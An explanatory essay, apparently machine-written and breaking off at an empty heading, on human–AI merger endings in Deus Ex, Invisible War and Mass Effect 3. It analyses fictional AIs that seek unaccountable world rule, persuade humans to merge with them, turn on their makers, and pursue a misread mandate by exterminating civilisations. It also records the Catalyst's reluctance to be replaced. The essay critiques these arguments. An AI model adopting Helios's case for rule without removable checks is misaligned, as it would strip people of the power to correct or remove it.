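# Human–AI merger endings in video games and their transhumanist readings

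## What is a merger ending, and which games have one?

*Deus Ex*, a video game that the American studio Ion Storm released in June 2000, ends with a decision about who will govern the world. The player controls JC Denton, an anti-terrorism agent with microscopic machines built into his body, who has reached the secret base at Area 51 to stop Bob Page, a billionaire about to seize global power. Three parties want Page gone, but they have different plans for what follows. Tracer Tong, a hacker from Hong Kong, asks Denton to blow up the base, through which all the world's electronic communications pass, so that people will return to life in small city-states. Morgan Everett, a leader of the secret Illuminati society, offers him a share in ruling from behind the scenes. Helios, an artificial intelligence (AI) that already runs the network, asks Denton to merge with it. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex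 decision* reprints the dialogue, in which Helios tells him, "With human understanding and network access, we can administrate the world."

A player who accepts that offer reaches a merger ending. In a merger ending, the player chooses to join a human being, or humanity as a whole, with an AI, and this resolves the plot. The sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003), also has one, and so does *Mass Effect 3* (2012), a space adventure by a different studio. Some technologists propose that people should join with AI in real life, and the company Merge Labs is named after this proposal.

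The definition excludes the fusion of two earlier AIs, Daedalus and Icarus, that created Helios, because no human took part and it comes at the start of the last act, not at the end of the story. Page is also trying to merge with Helios when Denton arrives, and the player's task is to prevent it. Merging is therefore both the villain's plan and one of the hero's options, so a player who agrees to merge with Helios presumably thinks it matters who does it. Tom Francis, the PC Gamer writer who chose this ending, gave this reason for his choice. He wrote that Helios needed a moral compass and that he would rather supply it himself than leave the job to Everett or Page.

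### What merger is not

Augmentation, the idea closest to merger, means adding devices to the body so that it can do more. Denton's augmentations let him run faster or pick out hostile people, and he has some of them from the start of the game. They have no aims of their own, so he remains one person, whereas merger adds a second mind. *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), a prequel by another studio, is about augmentation and has no merger ending. Its last choice, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Deus Ex* entry, determines the world's future attitude to augmenting human beings.

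Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer, which it need not share with any other mind. *Mass Effect 3* offers both uploading and merger. In the Control ending, the hero's consciousness replaces the AI that commands the enemy fleet. In the Synthesis ending, organic and machine life blend everywhere. Only Synthesis counts as a merger ending, though the distinction is not sharp, because a person who has become the mind of a fleet of machines is no longer human in any ordinary sense.

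An AI that rules without merging leaves people as they were and governs them from outside. Helios could do this, and has begun to. By the time it makes its offer, it has ordered the Hong Kong police to clear the roadblocks and has outlawed the triads, the city's crime syndicates. It wants to merge with Denton because it lacks human insight. In the first game at least, merger differs from machine rule in what happens to Denton. For everybody else the difference arguably changes little, since a merged ruler is still a ruler nobody elected. The first drawback PC Gamer lists is that the Helios ending is the only one of the three that puts a dictator in charge.

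### The three games

*Deus Ex* takes place in 2052, when a plague called the Gray Death is spreading and only the rich and powerful can get the vaccine. Denton begins as an agent of a United Nations force that fights terrorists, discovers that people made the plague and that his own employers serve the conspiracy behind it, and changes sides. The player sees the world through his eyes and can usually get past an obstacle by fighting, sneaking, hacking or talking. Warren Spector, who directed the game, wanted players to have as much freedom as possible, and in the last level they choose an ending through their actions, not from a menu. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?*, a critic's account of replaying the game after fifteen years, describes different tasks scattered through a huge level, after a whole game in which characters, even the bar staff, have argued about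 dictatorship, meritocracy and feudalism. The critic had misremembered the choice as something close to clicking one of three lines of dialogue, presented without warning. To merge, according to the fan-written Deus Ex Wiki, the player must deactivate the uplink locks, engage the primary router and then go to Helios.

*Invisible War*, also by Ion Storm, takes place twenty years later, after a period of war and depression called the Collapse. People who can afford it live in walled city enclaves. The hero, Alex D, is a clone from the same programme that produced Denton, and the player chooses whether Alex is a man or a woman. The first game had three incompatible endings, and the sequel combines them. In its history, Denton merged with Helios, the global network went down, and the Illuminati recovered their power in the aftermath.

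The last choice in *Invisible War* comes on Liberty Island in New York, where part of the old communication network survives. Whatever Alex has done before, the player can back any of the rival factions or kill all their leaders. The Illuminati want a surveillance state, and the Knights Templar, a militant religious group, want a theocracy. If the player kills every leader, the world falls into chaos and the Omar, a cult of cybernetic humans with a shared mind, inherit what is left. The merger option is Denton's plan to connect every human being to Helios through biomods, the sequel's name for augmentations, whereas only one man joins the AI in the first game.

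*Mass Effect 3*, by the Canadian studio BioWare, closes a trilogy. It is set in 2186, when humans share the galaxy with many other species. All are under attack from the Reapers, enormous, partly organic machines that return every 50,000 years to wipe out advanced civilisations. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human soldier who can be male or female. Players can carry the same Shepard through all three games, so decisions made in the first game (2007) still have effects in the third (2012). For most of the third game, Shepard wins allies and gathers forces while engineers build a superweapon, the Crucible.

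At the end Shepard reaches the top of a space station called the Citadel and meets the Catalyst, the AI that created the Reapers. It claims it did so to keep synthetic life (intelligent machines) from destroying organic life. Depending on the strength the player has gathered beforehand, it offers up to three ways to use the weapon. Destroy kills all synthetic life in the galaxy, Control puts Shepard in the Catalyst's place, and Synthesis turns every living thing into a hybrid of the organic and the synthetic. Many players hated the ending, and in June 2012 BioWare released a free extension, the *Extended Cut*, which added epilogues and let Shepard refuse the offer, in which case the Reapers win.

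*Mass Effect* offers options similar to those in *Deus Ex* but presents them quite differently. A character the player has only just met explains them all in a single conversation, and Shepard then acts on one of them. Ruined Chapel, a personal blog whose author admires both series, argues that *Mass Effect* is the better setting for such a decision because players have spent three games with characters they care about. The blogger also complains that players get little sense of what the endings mean, either before or after choosing.

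### What changes when the player chooses

In *Deus Ex*, a player who reaches the merger has spent an hour or so unlocking it and has walked Denton up to Helios. That makes it harder to regard the result as something the writers did to the character than it would be in a film, where everyone sees the same ending and no viewer brings it about. The player can also load a saved game, take another route and compare the endings, so a merger ending's appeal depends partly on how bad the alternatives look.

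The Rock Paper Shotgun critic chose Tong's new dark age at 22. Fifteen years later he chose Helios, largely because he objected to the alternatives. He thought cutting off communication would condemn billions to misery and death, and Everett had lied to a dying old man. He also thought a truly benevolent dictatorship would be the fairest form of government but was impossible, and since this was fantasy he would let it work. This falls well short of wanting an AI in charge of anything real, which is a reason to be careful about inferring what players believe about technology from an ending's popularity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction holds that the final question in *Deus Ex* "has no right answer" and that a player could consider any of the closing scenes the best.

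One objection to emphasizing choice is that, as GamesRadar's *The End(s)* points out, an ending by nature takes all choice out of the player's hands, however variable the last scene may seem. This is true of what follows the decision. The player who joins Helios watches a short scene and never gets to govern, and *Invisible War* then overrides the result by mixing it with the other two endings. But the player still makes the decision itself, and the loss of control afterward suits a merger story rather well, because the player loses control of Denton just as Denton stops being only himself.

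### Near cases

*Beneath a Steel Sky* (1994), a smaller game by the British studio Revolution Software, comes close to the definition without meeting it. The computer that runs Union City has become half organic and needs a human host to share its brain. It has the hero, Robert Foster, kidnapped to replace his father, the worn-out current host. Foster avoids the merger by plugging the circuit board of his robot friend Joey into the system. The game ends with Joey, a friendly AI, ruling the city and starting to turn it into a utopia.

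*Primordia* (2012), by Wormwood Studios, lets the player merge with MetroMind, the AI that controls the last city, as one of seven responses to it. But humanity is extinct and the hero, Horatio, is an android, so the merger is between two machines. MetroMind also threatens Horatio with death if he refuses.

### The vocabulary, and the question

People who write about these endings borrow their terms from philosophy and the technology industry. *Transhumanism* is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. *Posthumanism*, as used in critical theory (a family of approaches in the humanities that question accepted categories), is the view that "the human" is not a fixed category set apart from machines and animals. *Beyond Choices* (Davtyan, 2026), a university paper on *Deus Ex*, takes this sense of the term from an article by Mohammad Sadegh Ahmadian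 Attari and Laleh Atashi, who see challenging what a human is as part of posthumanism. A transhumanist can welcome Denton's merger as an improvement to a human being, while a posthumanist is more likely to see it as a sign that the line between Denton and Helios was never as clear as he supposed.

The *Singularity* is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses that of unaided humans and change becomes very fast. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the idea, includes in it the merger of people with their machines. Ruined Chapel calls the Helios ending basically Kurzweil's Singularity "adapted for dramatic purposes". The comparison fits the leap in intelligence, but in the game only one man makes it, and everyone else lives under the result. The nearest real equivalent of Denton's link with Helios is a *brain–computer interface* (BCI), a device that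 connects the brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals or sending signals to it.

*AI risk* is the danger that advanced AI harms or disempowers humanity, either because it pursues the wrong goals or because it serves a few people at the expense of the rest. The games contain both kinds. The Catalyst culls civilisations to protect life, and Page wants Helios for himself. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. *Autonomy* means both a person's control over their own mind and choices and a people's power to govern itself. One can be lost without the other, since Denton might keep his own will inside Helios while the world loses its power to govern itself. In *Invisible War* both are at stake, because Helios gains access to all human thought and governs by it.

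A merger ending can look like an escape from AI risk. If the human and the machine become one being, no separate AI remains to turn on humanity, and human values become part of the most powerful mind. It can equally look like a surrender of autonomy, a takeover to which the victim has agreed. PC Gamer's staff disagreed about which it was. Tony Ellis sided with the Illuminati, despite their flaws, because he wanted "human beings to control human destiny" and would not hand control to a machine. Francis thought that a dictator can go wrong only through stupidity or evil. Since Helios was not stupid and he himself was not evil, the remaining risk was that Helios was evil and would overpower him once they had joined. He guessed that it would not, because Helios could want things but did not know what to want, and so needed a human to tell it good from bad. Whether merger is an escape or a surrender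 depends largely on whether he was right.

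## What happens when JC Denton merges with Helios in Deus Ex?

Helios grew out of a surveillance system. Everett, the Illuminati leader, designed an AI called Daedalus to search the world's intercepted messages for subversive ones, and a fragment of its code runs on every communication device on the planet. The Illuminati used Daedalus until Page seized Majestic 12, an organisation they had secretly controlled, and took the AI with it. Majestic 12 labelled anyone who resisted it a terrorist, and Daedalus's task was to fight terrorists. According to the Deus Ex Wiki's reconstruction from the game's dialogue, Daedalus compared Majestic 12's conduct with its idea of a terrorist group and concluded that Majestic 12 was one.

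The player first meets Daedalus as an unknown correspondent who helps Denton escape from a Majestic 12 cell. It arranges a helicopter for him and sends him to Hong Kong to destroy the machine that makes the plague, so for several missions Denton has an AI as a helpful ally. When Denton suggests that it rebelled, Everett calls its behaviour "more of a pattern-matching error". Ion Storm had planned a different origin in its design document, the Deus Ex Bible, where Daedalus becomes conscious by accident, notices how badly people live under the secret societies and goes looking for a cure. The finished game leaves almost all of this out. Its Daedalus helps humanity because its owners gave it a poor definition that happened to describe the owners themselves.

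Page responds with Icarus, a modified copy of Daedalus that he expects to control, and it begins to displace the original across the network. Everett and his allies help Daedalus fight back by giving it new abilities, such as erasing memory and shutting down other programs, and plan to let it attack through the American military's networks. Denton connects Daedalus to those networks at Vandenberg Air Force Base, and the two programs fuse into Helios. Page intended this, having monitored Daedalus all along through the Aquinas Protocol, the surveillance software at Area 51. Sam Carter, a former colleague of Denton's, doubts that Page has won as completely as he thinks, since parts of Daedalus may still be active.

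### Morpheus and the wish for a god

Before the trip to Vandenberg, the player can find Everett's first prototype, Morpheus, in a locked room of his house. Everett kept it as a parlour trick for guests, who could ask it what it knew about them.

Morpheus tells Denton that people need someone to observe and judge them. In the lines collected on the Deus Ex Wiki, it says that gods met this need first, then fame, and that self-aware surveillance systems will meet it next. Morpheus says that without the desire for judgment, groups could not hold together and there would be no civilisation. It also tells Denton that "God was a dream of good government" and that human beings will soon make a god for themselves.

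Morpheus is a data-mining program, so its confidence that people want someone to collect data about them deserves some suspicion. Its argument also overlooks that a person can want other people's attention and approval without wanting to be governed by them. Celebrities, for example, do not usually let their audiences run their lives. But if Morpheus is right, Helios will not have to force itself on anybody, because people already want what it offers.

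### Page's rival merger

Page has been preparing to become that god since the opening scene, in which he tells an associate that the two of them will be crowned kings, "Or better than kings. Gods." *Deus Ex Story*, a fan's annotated collection of the game's texts, reprints notes that the player can find at Area 51. In one, a technician reports that the team has fixed the last faults in the link and that Page wants to connect himself to Helios as soon as the final tests finish. The technician is not sure this is a good idea but leaves it to the doctors. Page has also asked for four fusion generators to support the procedure, though any one could probably run the whole complex for a month. In another note, someone who has evidently broken down under the strain calls Page "the God we made" and waits for his forgiveness.

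Helios tells Denton, "I do not wish to wait for Bob Page," in the lines that PC Gamer reprints, and helps him reach the routers that Page has told his guards to keep everyone away from. According to GameBanshee's walkthrough, Helios gives Denton a login in Page's own name, with the password "uberalles". The login for the primary router is "icarus". Its password, "panopticon", suits the equipment Denton is switching on, since it is the name of Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

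TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling conventions, attributes the refusal to the purposes Helios inherited from Daedalus, which existed to identify threats to world order, and Icarus, which existed to establish a new one. Helios therefore identifies Page as a threat to the new order. On this reading, Helios rejects Page for practical reasons, as a company might reject an unstable chief executive, so its refusal does not show that it has a conscience.

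### The case Helios makes

*The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an essay by nulltheorem, describes in detail two conversations in which Helios argues for its own rule. It compares Helios with AM, the computer that kills all but five people and tortures the survivors in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*.

In their first conversation, Helios gives Denton orders, and he objects that it is just a machine. Helios replies that people invented checks and balances because they recognised that they were unfit to govern themselves without them, so a constitution is already a decision-making system built on distrust of the people who operate it. Helios calls itself a more advanced system of the same kind, without the human element that made the old one unstable. It also claims to lack the ambition that has set human rulers against each other throughout history. Denton answers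 that political competition has value even when it is messy, and tells Helios that he will think about it.

Helios makes a better argument than most villains do, but it gets democracy wrong in one important respect. Checks and balances improve decisions, and they also let people stop or remove a ruler. Helios keeps the first function and drops the second without mentioning it. Its claim to have no ambition is also doubtful, because a system without ambition would presumably not mind waiting for Page or anyone else.

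By the second conversation, Helios has changed its tone. It says it has existed in isolation and describes itself as "Pure. Disconnected. Alone. Stagnant." It has the computing power and the network, but it cannot govern well by itself because it lacks human understanding. This is a large concession, because the first argument treated the human element as the fault in the system, and Helios now says it needs that element back, in the form of one person. Nulltheorem takes the change at face value, as an intelligence recognising that more computing power will not teach it what to want.

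When Denton asks what will happen to him, Helios answers, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." Nulltheorem reads this as a theory of identity in which the self consists of what it chooses, and Denton survives because the merged being carries out his choice. *Shoot, Strafe, Soliloquy*, a University of Warwick web page on storytelling in games, also quotes the next line, "we can choose to lead humanity away from this darkness". The "we" in "We are our choices" can mean people in general, but in the next line it means Denton and Helios, who is already speaking for both of them.

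This is weak reassurance. If a person is his choices, Denton remains himself only as long as the choices are his, and after the merger he will make them jointly with a much larger mind. By Helios's own standard, then, he has some reason to expect that he will not survive, or will survive only in part. Helios honours the choice Denton is about to make but does not address what he asked.

### What the other two endings do with Helios

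Everett tells Denton to spare Helios and the facility because the two men can make them serve their purposes. When Denton suggests ending the tyranny altogether, Everett replies that there is "such a thing as a compassionate conspiracy". Because the AI stays a tool in his ending, there is no danger that it will pursue its own aims, but a few unelected people could still use it as they like.

Tong's ending destroys Helios along with Page and the base. Denton protests that this is overkill and that another Stone Age would be no improvement. Tong replies that as long as technology reaches the whole world, somebody will control the world, and if Page does not, then Everett or some other member of the Illuminati will. This objection applies to Helios and Denton too, however good their intentions. Tong wants government small enough for its citizens to understand. By contrast, Everett and Helios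 both believe the world has become too complex for its citizens to understand, and they disagree only about who should understand it on the citizens' behalf.

This makes Tong the only one of the three to address the concentration of power that worries most people about the merger. His remedy is far worse than Helios's, at least in the short run. PC Gamer lists poor education and probable small wars among its drawbacks, which seems mild for a world that has just lost all long-distance communication during a plague.

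Each ending closes with a quotation, listed on the Deus Ex Wiki. Everett's is Satan's line about preferring to reign in hell, from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Tong's, from Kahlil Gibran, describes people who once obeyed kings and now kneel only to truth. For Helios the designers chose Voltaire's remark that if there were no god it would be necessary to invent him. Voltaire meant that society needs the belief, but in Area 51 someone has built an actual god, as Morpheus predicted. Nulltheorem takes the quotation as hopeful, since this god contains a human being who chose to become part of it. The quotation can just as easily be read as a comment on people who get rid of one master and cannot manage without another.

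### Does Denton correct Helios, or only give it a human face?

The hopeful view rests on what Denton contributes. Nulltheorem argues that Helios starts out dangerously close to AM, convinced that it knows better and inclined to treat human freedom as a problem. On this account, Denton saves Helios by arguing back. His defence of democratic struggle shows Helios the kind of judgment it lacks, and Helios waits for him when it could have gone ahead without him.

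Helios's waiting for Denton doesn't prove that it respects his judgment, because it would have to wait either way. It needs someone to work the locks and the router by hand, and Denton is the only candidate there apart from Page's own staff.

The way Helios selects its human partner raises a more serious problem. Helios says it needs Denton because it cannot tell good from bad by itself, yet it has already chosen him over Page. If it chose on moral grounds, it already has a moral sense and needs Denton less than it claims. If it chose on other grounds, its preference is no evidence that Denton is the right person to supply a moral sense. Either way, by choosing who will guide its moral judgment, Helios has a good deal of control over what that guidance will be.

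Denton is also an odd representative of humanity. *Deus Ex Story* reprints an e-mail in which Page orders the killing of Denton's parents and has the boy moved to a school in Switzerland, where Page's people can supervise him. Records in a cloning laboratory at Area 51 give Denton an assigned date of birth much earlier than the date he was created, and *Deus Ex Story* concludes that he is a clone with accelerated growth and implanted memories. It admits that the two accounts do not fit together very well, but in both of them Majestic 12's leaders shaped his upbringing. They also built Icarus. Page therefore helped shape both Denton and Helios, although neither turned out as he intended.

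In practice, Helios acquires the player's values. Austin Grossman, one of the writers, says in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Deus Ex at 20*, an oral history of the game's development, that Denton had to be somewhat blank because the player makes his decisions. But the merger doesn't depend on how Denton behaved earlier in the game. The ending is determined by what he does in the last mission, so a player who has spared everyone and a player who has shot every bystander in Hong Kong receive the same offer and the same closing scene. Tom Francis of PC Gamer relied on not being evil himself, but Helios would have merged with him either way.

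The game gives little reason to believe that merging corrects the AI. Merging does add a human will, which could make a great difference, and Denton has already shown that he can refuse orders from people who expected him to obey. But the merged ruler has no one outside it who can tell it that it has gone wrong. Denton could do that in his first conversation with Helios, when he was still a separate person, armed and able to blow up the building.

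### How Ion Storm arrived at the ending

The idea of the merger predates most of the game. Steve Powers, a level designer, recalls in the oral history that the team pitched a spy game called *Shooter* after its previous employer, Looking Glass, closed its Austin office. The hero was to be an agent who controlled nanotechnology. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, one version of that concept let Denton merge with an AI called Adam, located on a space station named Helios.

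In the later design document, the last mission was to take place on a moon base, where Denton had to stop Ada, whom the Deus Ex Wiki quotes the document as describing as "an AI that wanted to become 'benevolent' world dictator". Ion Storm cut the moon base and gave Ada's part to Daedalus and Helios. Helios wants much the same thing as Ada. The developers had first imagined the player joining such an AI, then defeating it, and finally left the decision to the player. The game does not carry over the document's scepticism about the AI's benevolence, though some players share it.

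Warren Spector also wanted a fourth ending, in which Denton would side with Page and presumably let him merge with Helios, but the team ran out of time. Part of the idea remains in the scene where Page, near defeat, offers Denton control of Europe. Losing this ending weakened the game's argument, because players could have compared the same AI merged with two different people. Without it, they have to assume that the choice of human matters.

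Much else in the story changed late. Sheldon Pacotti, the lead writer, joined partway through and rewrote the script. He credits Harvey Smith, the lead level designer, with taking the whole plot home and returning with a draft that gave it its tight final shape. To try to meet its deadline, the team cut a White House mission in which the Illuminati had replaced the president with a clone. Spector asked the publisher for three more months but was refused. Pacotti also says he was probably the source of any allusions in the game to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault made Bentham's panopticon famous as a model of modern power, so the router's password may be one of these allusions.

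### What Invisible War does with the merger

Smith, who directed *Invisible War*, thought its blend of the first game's three endings was more interesting than any one of them alone. According to the official guide, as quoted on the Deus Ex Wiki, Denton had meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati, but the merger went wrong and left him in something like a coma. He and his brother Paul could not protect governments from the warlords who followed. Helios had argued for itself by claiming it could administer the world, but it was unable to govern during the worst crisis in the world's history.

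Merging thus turned out to carry a technical risk, which nobody in the first game had discussed with Denton, as well as a moral one. Despite its intelligence, the combined being cannot repair itself. In an early script for the sequel, which The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex* reproduces, the hero Alex has to transfer the design of his or her own biomods to the joint core of Denton and Helios before Denton can wake.

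Denton's supporters have meanwhile founded ApostleCorp, which secretly works to spread microscopic machines that will prepare people's bodies for biomods. Tong is its head researcher, although he once wanted to abolish global communications. Once everyone has the same abilities and the same link to Helios, nobody will have an advantage. This is in effect a direct democracy without ballots, since a government that can read everyone's thoughts already knows how they would vote.

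The plan addresses the most common complaint about the first merger, that one man's conscience stands in for humanity's, by including everyone's. It also addresses Tong's objection in a way, because if nobody is outside the network, no outsider can use it to control the people inside.

The other factions reject Denton's plan. The Templars regard biomodification as a corruption of the human body, and in the early script one of their recruits, Alex's former classmate Billie Adams, plants explosives to destroy the Helios core and Denton's mind with it. The Illuminati want to keep managing society themselves. Their leaders, Chad Dumier and Nicolette DuClare, secretly run both the World Trade Organization (WTO), which governs the rich enclaves, and the Order, the religious movement that opposes it. When Alex accuses them of inventing a phony conflict, DuClare replies that every society has a conflict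 between business and idealism, and that they mean to develop both sides and then unite them in an open, secular society. She claims that their work "has always done more good than harm". According to PC Gamer, the sham rivalry keeps people too busy to start real wars. This system depends on secrets, so it could not survive if everyone were connected to everyone else.

The Illuminati's motives are plainly selfish, but ApostleCorp's plan has problems of its own. People want incompatible things, and knowing exactly what each person wants does not settle whose wish should prevail. Under this plan, Helios decides how to weigh a strong desire against a common one, or a long-term interest against an impulse. People's passing thoughts are also a poor guide to how they would vote after hearing the other side.

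PC Gamer judged that the ending "seems to lead to a perfect society with no drawbacks" and concluded that Ion Storm approved of it, disapproved of Tong's ending and was ambivalent about Everett's. Even though the writers can make the plan succeed in their story, it is still unfair to the people it enrols. In 2052 Helios asked Denton, who could have refused, but twenty years later Alex accepts for the entire human race, most of whom have never heard of the offer. The plan also ends the open contest between people who disagree and have to persuade one another, which Denton defended when he first argued with Helios.

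## What does the Synthesis ending of Mass Effect 3 do, and why is it offered?

In the Synthesis ending of *Mass Effect 3*, Commander Shepard accepts a merger on behalf of every living thing in the galaxy, whereas one person in *Invisible War* accepts one for the human race alone. The Catalyst, the AI that controls the Reapers, makes the offer while their fleet fights Shepard's allies outside. It seems an unlikely proposal from an AI that has spent most of its existence killing civilisations, and the explanation begins with what its makers asked it to do.

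### What the makers asked for

In *Leviathan*, an add-on to the main game, Shepard dives into an ocean and finds one of the Leviathans, enormous creatures whose species ruled the galaxy before the Reapers existed, according to a fan's transcript, *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*. The Leviathans controlled the minds of other species and took tribute from them, but those species kept building machines that then destroyed their makers. As the Leviathan explains, "Tribute does not flow from a dead race." The Leviathans therefore built an intelligence with a mandate "to preserve life at any cost".

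The AI studied how civilisations develop and created an army of pawns to collect physical data from living things across the galaxy. Then the pawns turned on the Leviathans without warning. The AI made the first Reaper, Harbinger, out of its makers, and has harvested the galaxy's advanced species in cycles ever since. It also had the Reapers build the mass relays, which let ships cross the galaxy quickly, to shorten the time between harvests.

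This is a fairly well-constructed example of an alignment failure. The Leviathans wanted tribute, but they asked the AI to preserve life, presumably because they thought this would secure it, and they set no limit on the harm this could cause. The AI apparently took "life" to mean life in general, plus a stored record of each species, and attached no value to living individuals. On that interpretation, the harvest fulfils the mandate because it removes a civilisation before its machines can kill everyone, preserves its bodies and knowledge as a Reaper, and leaves younger species to develop. If the Leviathans had ruled out killing, or had merely asked the AI to spare them, it would have needed a different plan.

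When Shepard says that everyone is now suffering for the Leviathans' mistake, the creature replies, "There was no mistake. It still serves its purpose." The reply is odd from a descendant of the few survivors and probably comes largely from pride, but it is true in the narrow sense that the AI never abandoned its goal. Daedalus, in *Deus Ex*, also turned on its owners by applying their instructions more consistently than they had expected, with much better results for everyone else.

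### The Catalyst's argument

By the time Shepard meets it, the AI has developed its mandate into a theory of history. *Mass Effect 3 – Catalyst/Intelligence Conversation*, another fan transcript, which its compiler checked against the Extended Cut's dialogue file, records each step. In the Catalyst's account, organic beings build machines to improve their lives. The machines can do only so much unless their makers let them evolve, and machines that evolve must "by definition" surpass their makers. The two sides then fight, and without intervention the machines would eventually destroy all organic life. "The created will always rebel against their creators," the Catalyst says, and it regards the harvest as a way to stop the sequence before the last step.

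The argument has two weak steps. Surpassing someone is not in itself a reason to fight them, and a war between one species and its machines is far smaller than the extinction of all organic life in a galaxy. The Catalyst does have some evidence, since the Leviathans had repeatedly watched their subject species die this way. But the Reapers have since harvested each advanced civilisation before anyone could learn whether it would make a lasting peace with its machines.

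A reader commenting on Overthinking It's *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices* also raised a practical objection. If a hostile race of machines threatened all organic life, the Reapers are powerful enough that they could destroy those machines. The Catalyst never explains why it must kill the potential victims as well.

### The geth and EDI

Earlier in the game, the player may have seen a counterexample to the Catalyst's theory that conflict between synthetic beings and their creators is inevitable. A species called the quarians built the geth, a race of networked machines, as a labour force. When the geth began to ask questions about their own existence, the quarians tried to shut them all down, and the geth fought back and drove them into exile. About three centuries later, Shepard can arrange peace between them. TV Tropes lists this among the reasons fans doubt the Catalyst's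 theory.

The geth did rebel, which is consistent with the Catalyst's slogan. But they rebelled in self-defence, and the same Overthinking It reader notes that they passed up two opportunities to wipe out their creators. This contradicts the claim on which the harvest depends, that machines will go on to exterminate organic life.

EDI, the AI that operates Shepard's ship, the *Normandy*, is a more personal counterexample. Young notes in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49* that a ruthless organisation called Cerberus built her from Reaper technology, and that once free of her restrictions she fell in love with the ship's pilot and repeatedly risked her life for the crew. He concludes that the only AIs that seem to threaten organic life are the ones whose purpose was to save it from AI. That overstates the case a little, because the geth were the main enemies in the first game. His complaint about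 the storytelling is harder to answer. He says one could call the geth an exception, but players would then have to ignore what the story has shown them to accept the ending.

A defender of the Catalyst could reply that a peace only weeks old is little evidence of what will happen over thousands of years, and that the Reapers have seen far more history than Shepard has. In some playthroughs there is no peace, because the quarians destroy the geth or the geth destroy the quarians, and those players reach the Catalyst having just learned the opposite lesson. Megan Crouse, in Den of Geek's *Mass Effect*, finds several points in the story that support the Reapers' view and suggest that cyborgs are superior to biological creatures.

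Still, the Catalyst kills whole civilisations on the strength of a prediction, so the burden of proof surely falls on it. Shepard objects that organics would rather keep their own form and that the harvest is itself a war, but never mentions the geth in the transcript, so the Catalyst never has to meet that burden. The writers may have had a good answer, but a player who made peace between the geth and their creators only hours earlier cannot raise the example.

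### What each option costs

The Catalyst offers alternatives to the harvest because it has concluded that the harvest no longer works. It takes Shepard's arrival as proof, since no organic being had reached it before. The Crucible, the superweapon that Shepard's allies built, has also changed the Catalyst and opened new possibilities. The Catalyst cannot carry these out itself, so it needs a human to act, as Helios does.

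| Option | The Reapers | Other machines | Organic life | Shepard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Die | Die, including the geth and EDI | Survives, with damage that depends on the player's military strength | Dies, though with enough military strength the last shot hints at survival |
| Control | Obey Shepard | Survive | Stays organic | Loses the body; thoughts and memories go on and direct the Reapers |
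| Synthesis | Stop the harvest and help to rebuild | Gain an understanding of organic life | Becomes partly synthetic | Dies; the Crucible spreads Shepard's "energy" through the galaxy |
| Refusal | Win | Perish in the harvest | Loses every advanced civilisation | Dies |

The Catalyst judges these options by whether they solve the problem its makers gave it, whereas Shepard has come to stop the Reapers. Destroy stops the Reapers, but the Catalyst thinks it leaves its own problem unsolved, because the survivors' children will build new machines and "the peace won't last". Destroy is also the option that punishes players for befriending machines, because it kills the geth even if they have just joined the war on Shepard's side.

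The Illusive Man, the head of Cerberus, wanted Control all along. The Catalyst says he could never have taken command of the Reapers because they already controlled him. Shepard can, but will lose "everything you have". The Catalyst does not look forward to being replaced but says it would have to accept it. Control leaves the Reapers in existence, and its outcome depends entirely on the character of the person commanding them, much as the Helios ending depends on Denton's. RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* notes that Shepard's tone in the closing narration varies with how mercifully or ruthlessly the player has behaved. *Deus Ex* has no such link between the player's conduct and the ending's tone.

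The Catalyst prefers Synthesis, which it calls "the ideal solution". It says that organic beings seek perfection through technology while machines seek it through understanding, so each has what the other wants. If every living thing is both organic and synthetic, there are no longer two sides to go to war. Synthesis also fits the Catalyst's original purpose. It tells Shepard that its first job, before the Reapers, was to oversee relations between organic and synthetic life and "to establish a connection" between them. It promises that Synthesis will connect the civilisations stored inside the Reapers to everyone else.

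It is less clear how this would bring peace, since humans are all made of the same material and still fight one another. When Shepard asks whether there will be peace, the Catalyst answers that the cycle will end and the Reapers will stop harvesting. That is worth a great deal, but it is only a promise that the Catalyst will stop its own attacks. The Catalyst does not say whether merged beings would get along, or whether they would build new machines and come into conflict with those. It also does not explain the physical process beyond saying that the Crucible will rewrite all life into "a new...DNA", so the player has to take the enemy commander's word for the result.

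Refusal, which BioWare added in the Extended Cut, lets Shepard reject all of the Catalyst's options. In a third transcript, *Mass Effect 3 – Liara's Time Capsule and the Refusal Ending*, Shepard claims to be fighting for everyone's right to choose their own fate and would rather die free. "So be it," the Catalyst replies. "The cycle continues." Everyone Shepard knew dies. Fifty thousand years later, a recording by Liara T'Soni, an archaeologist in Shepard's crew, is still playing in an underground chamber, along with the blueprints of the Crucible. An alien adult then tells a child that those who came before "fought a terrible war so we wouldn't have to". Some later civilisation has therefore escaped the Reapers. The scene doesn't explain how, and that civilisation may well have used one of the options Shepard turned down. RPG Site considers this more a game over than an ending, and a player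 can also trigger it by shooting the Catalyst.

### Unlocking Synthesis

Players can choose Synthesis only if they have enough military strength, which the game scores by adding up the war assets they collect throughout, such as fleets, allies and specialists. According to RPG Site, the original release and the Extended Cut both require an effective score of 2,800. Gamepressure's *Mass Effect 3* guide says the Catalyst does not mention Synthesis below that score. Players with very low scores get no choice, and the outcome depends on whether they chose to destroy an enemy base in the previous game.

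In 2012 the effective score was the total multiplied by a readiness percentage, which players could raise through multiplayer matches and other activities outside the main story. At 50% readiness, players needed a total of 5,600 to reach 2,800. The *Legendary Edition*, the 2021 remaster of the trilogy, dropped the percentage and set the threshold at a total of 6,200. RPG Site reckons the effort is about the same.

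Destroy has the most demanding score requirement of the three endings. The brief shot suggesting that Shepard has survived took at least 4,000 points in the original release and 3,100 in the Extended Cut, and it takes 7,400 in the *Legendary Edition*. If the endings are ranked by score at all, a living Shepard and a galaxy without machines rank above a merged galaxy. Synthesis can still look like the designers' preferred ending because it is the last of the three to appear and its beam of light is straight ahead in the final scene, with Control up a ramp to the left and Destroy up a ramp to the right.

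### The March 2012 version and the Extended Cut

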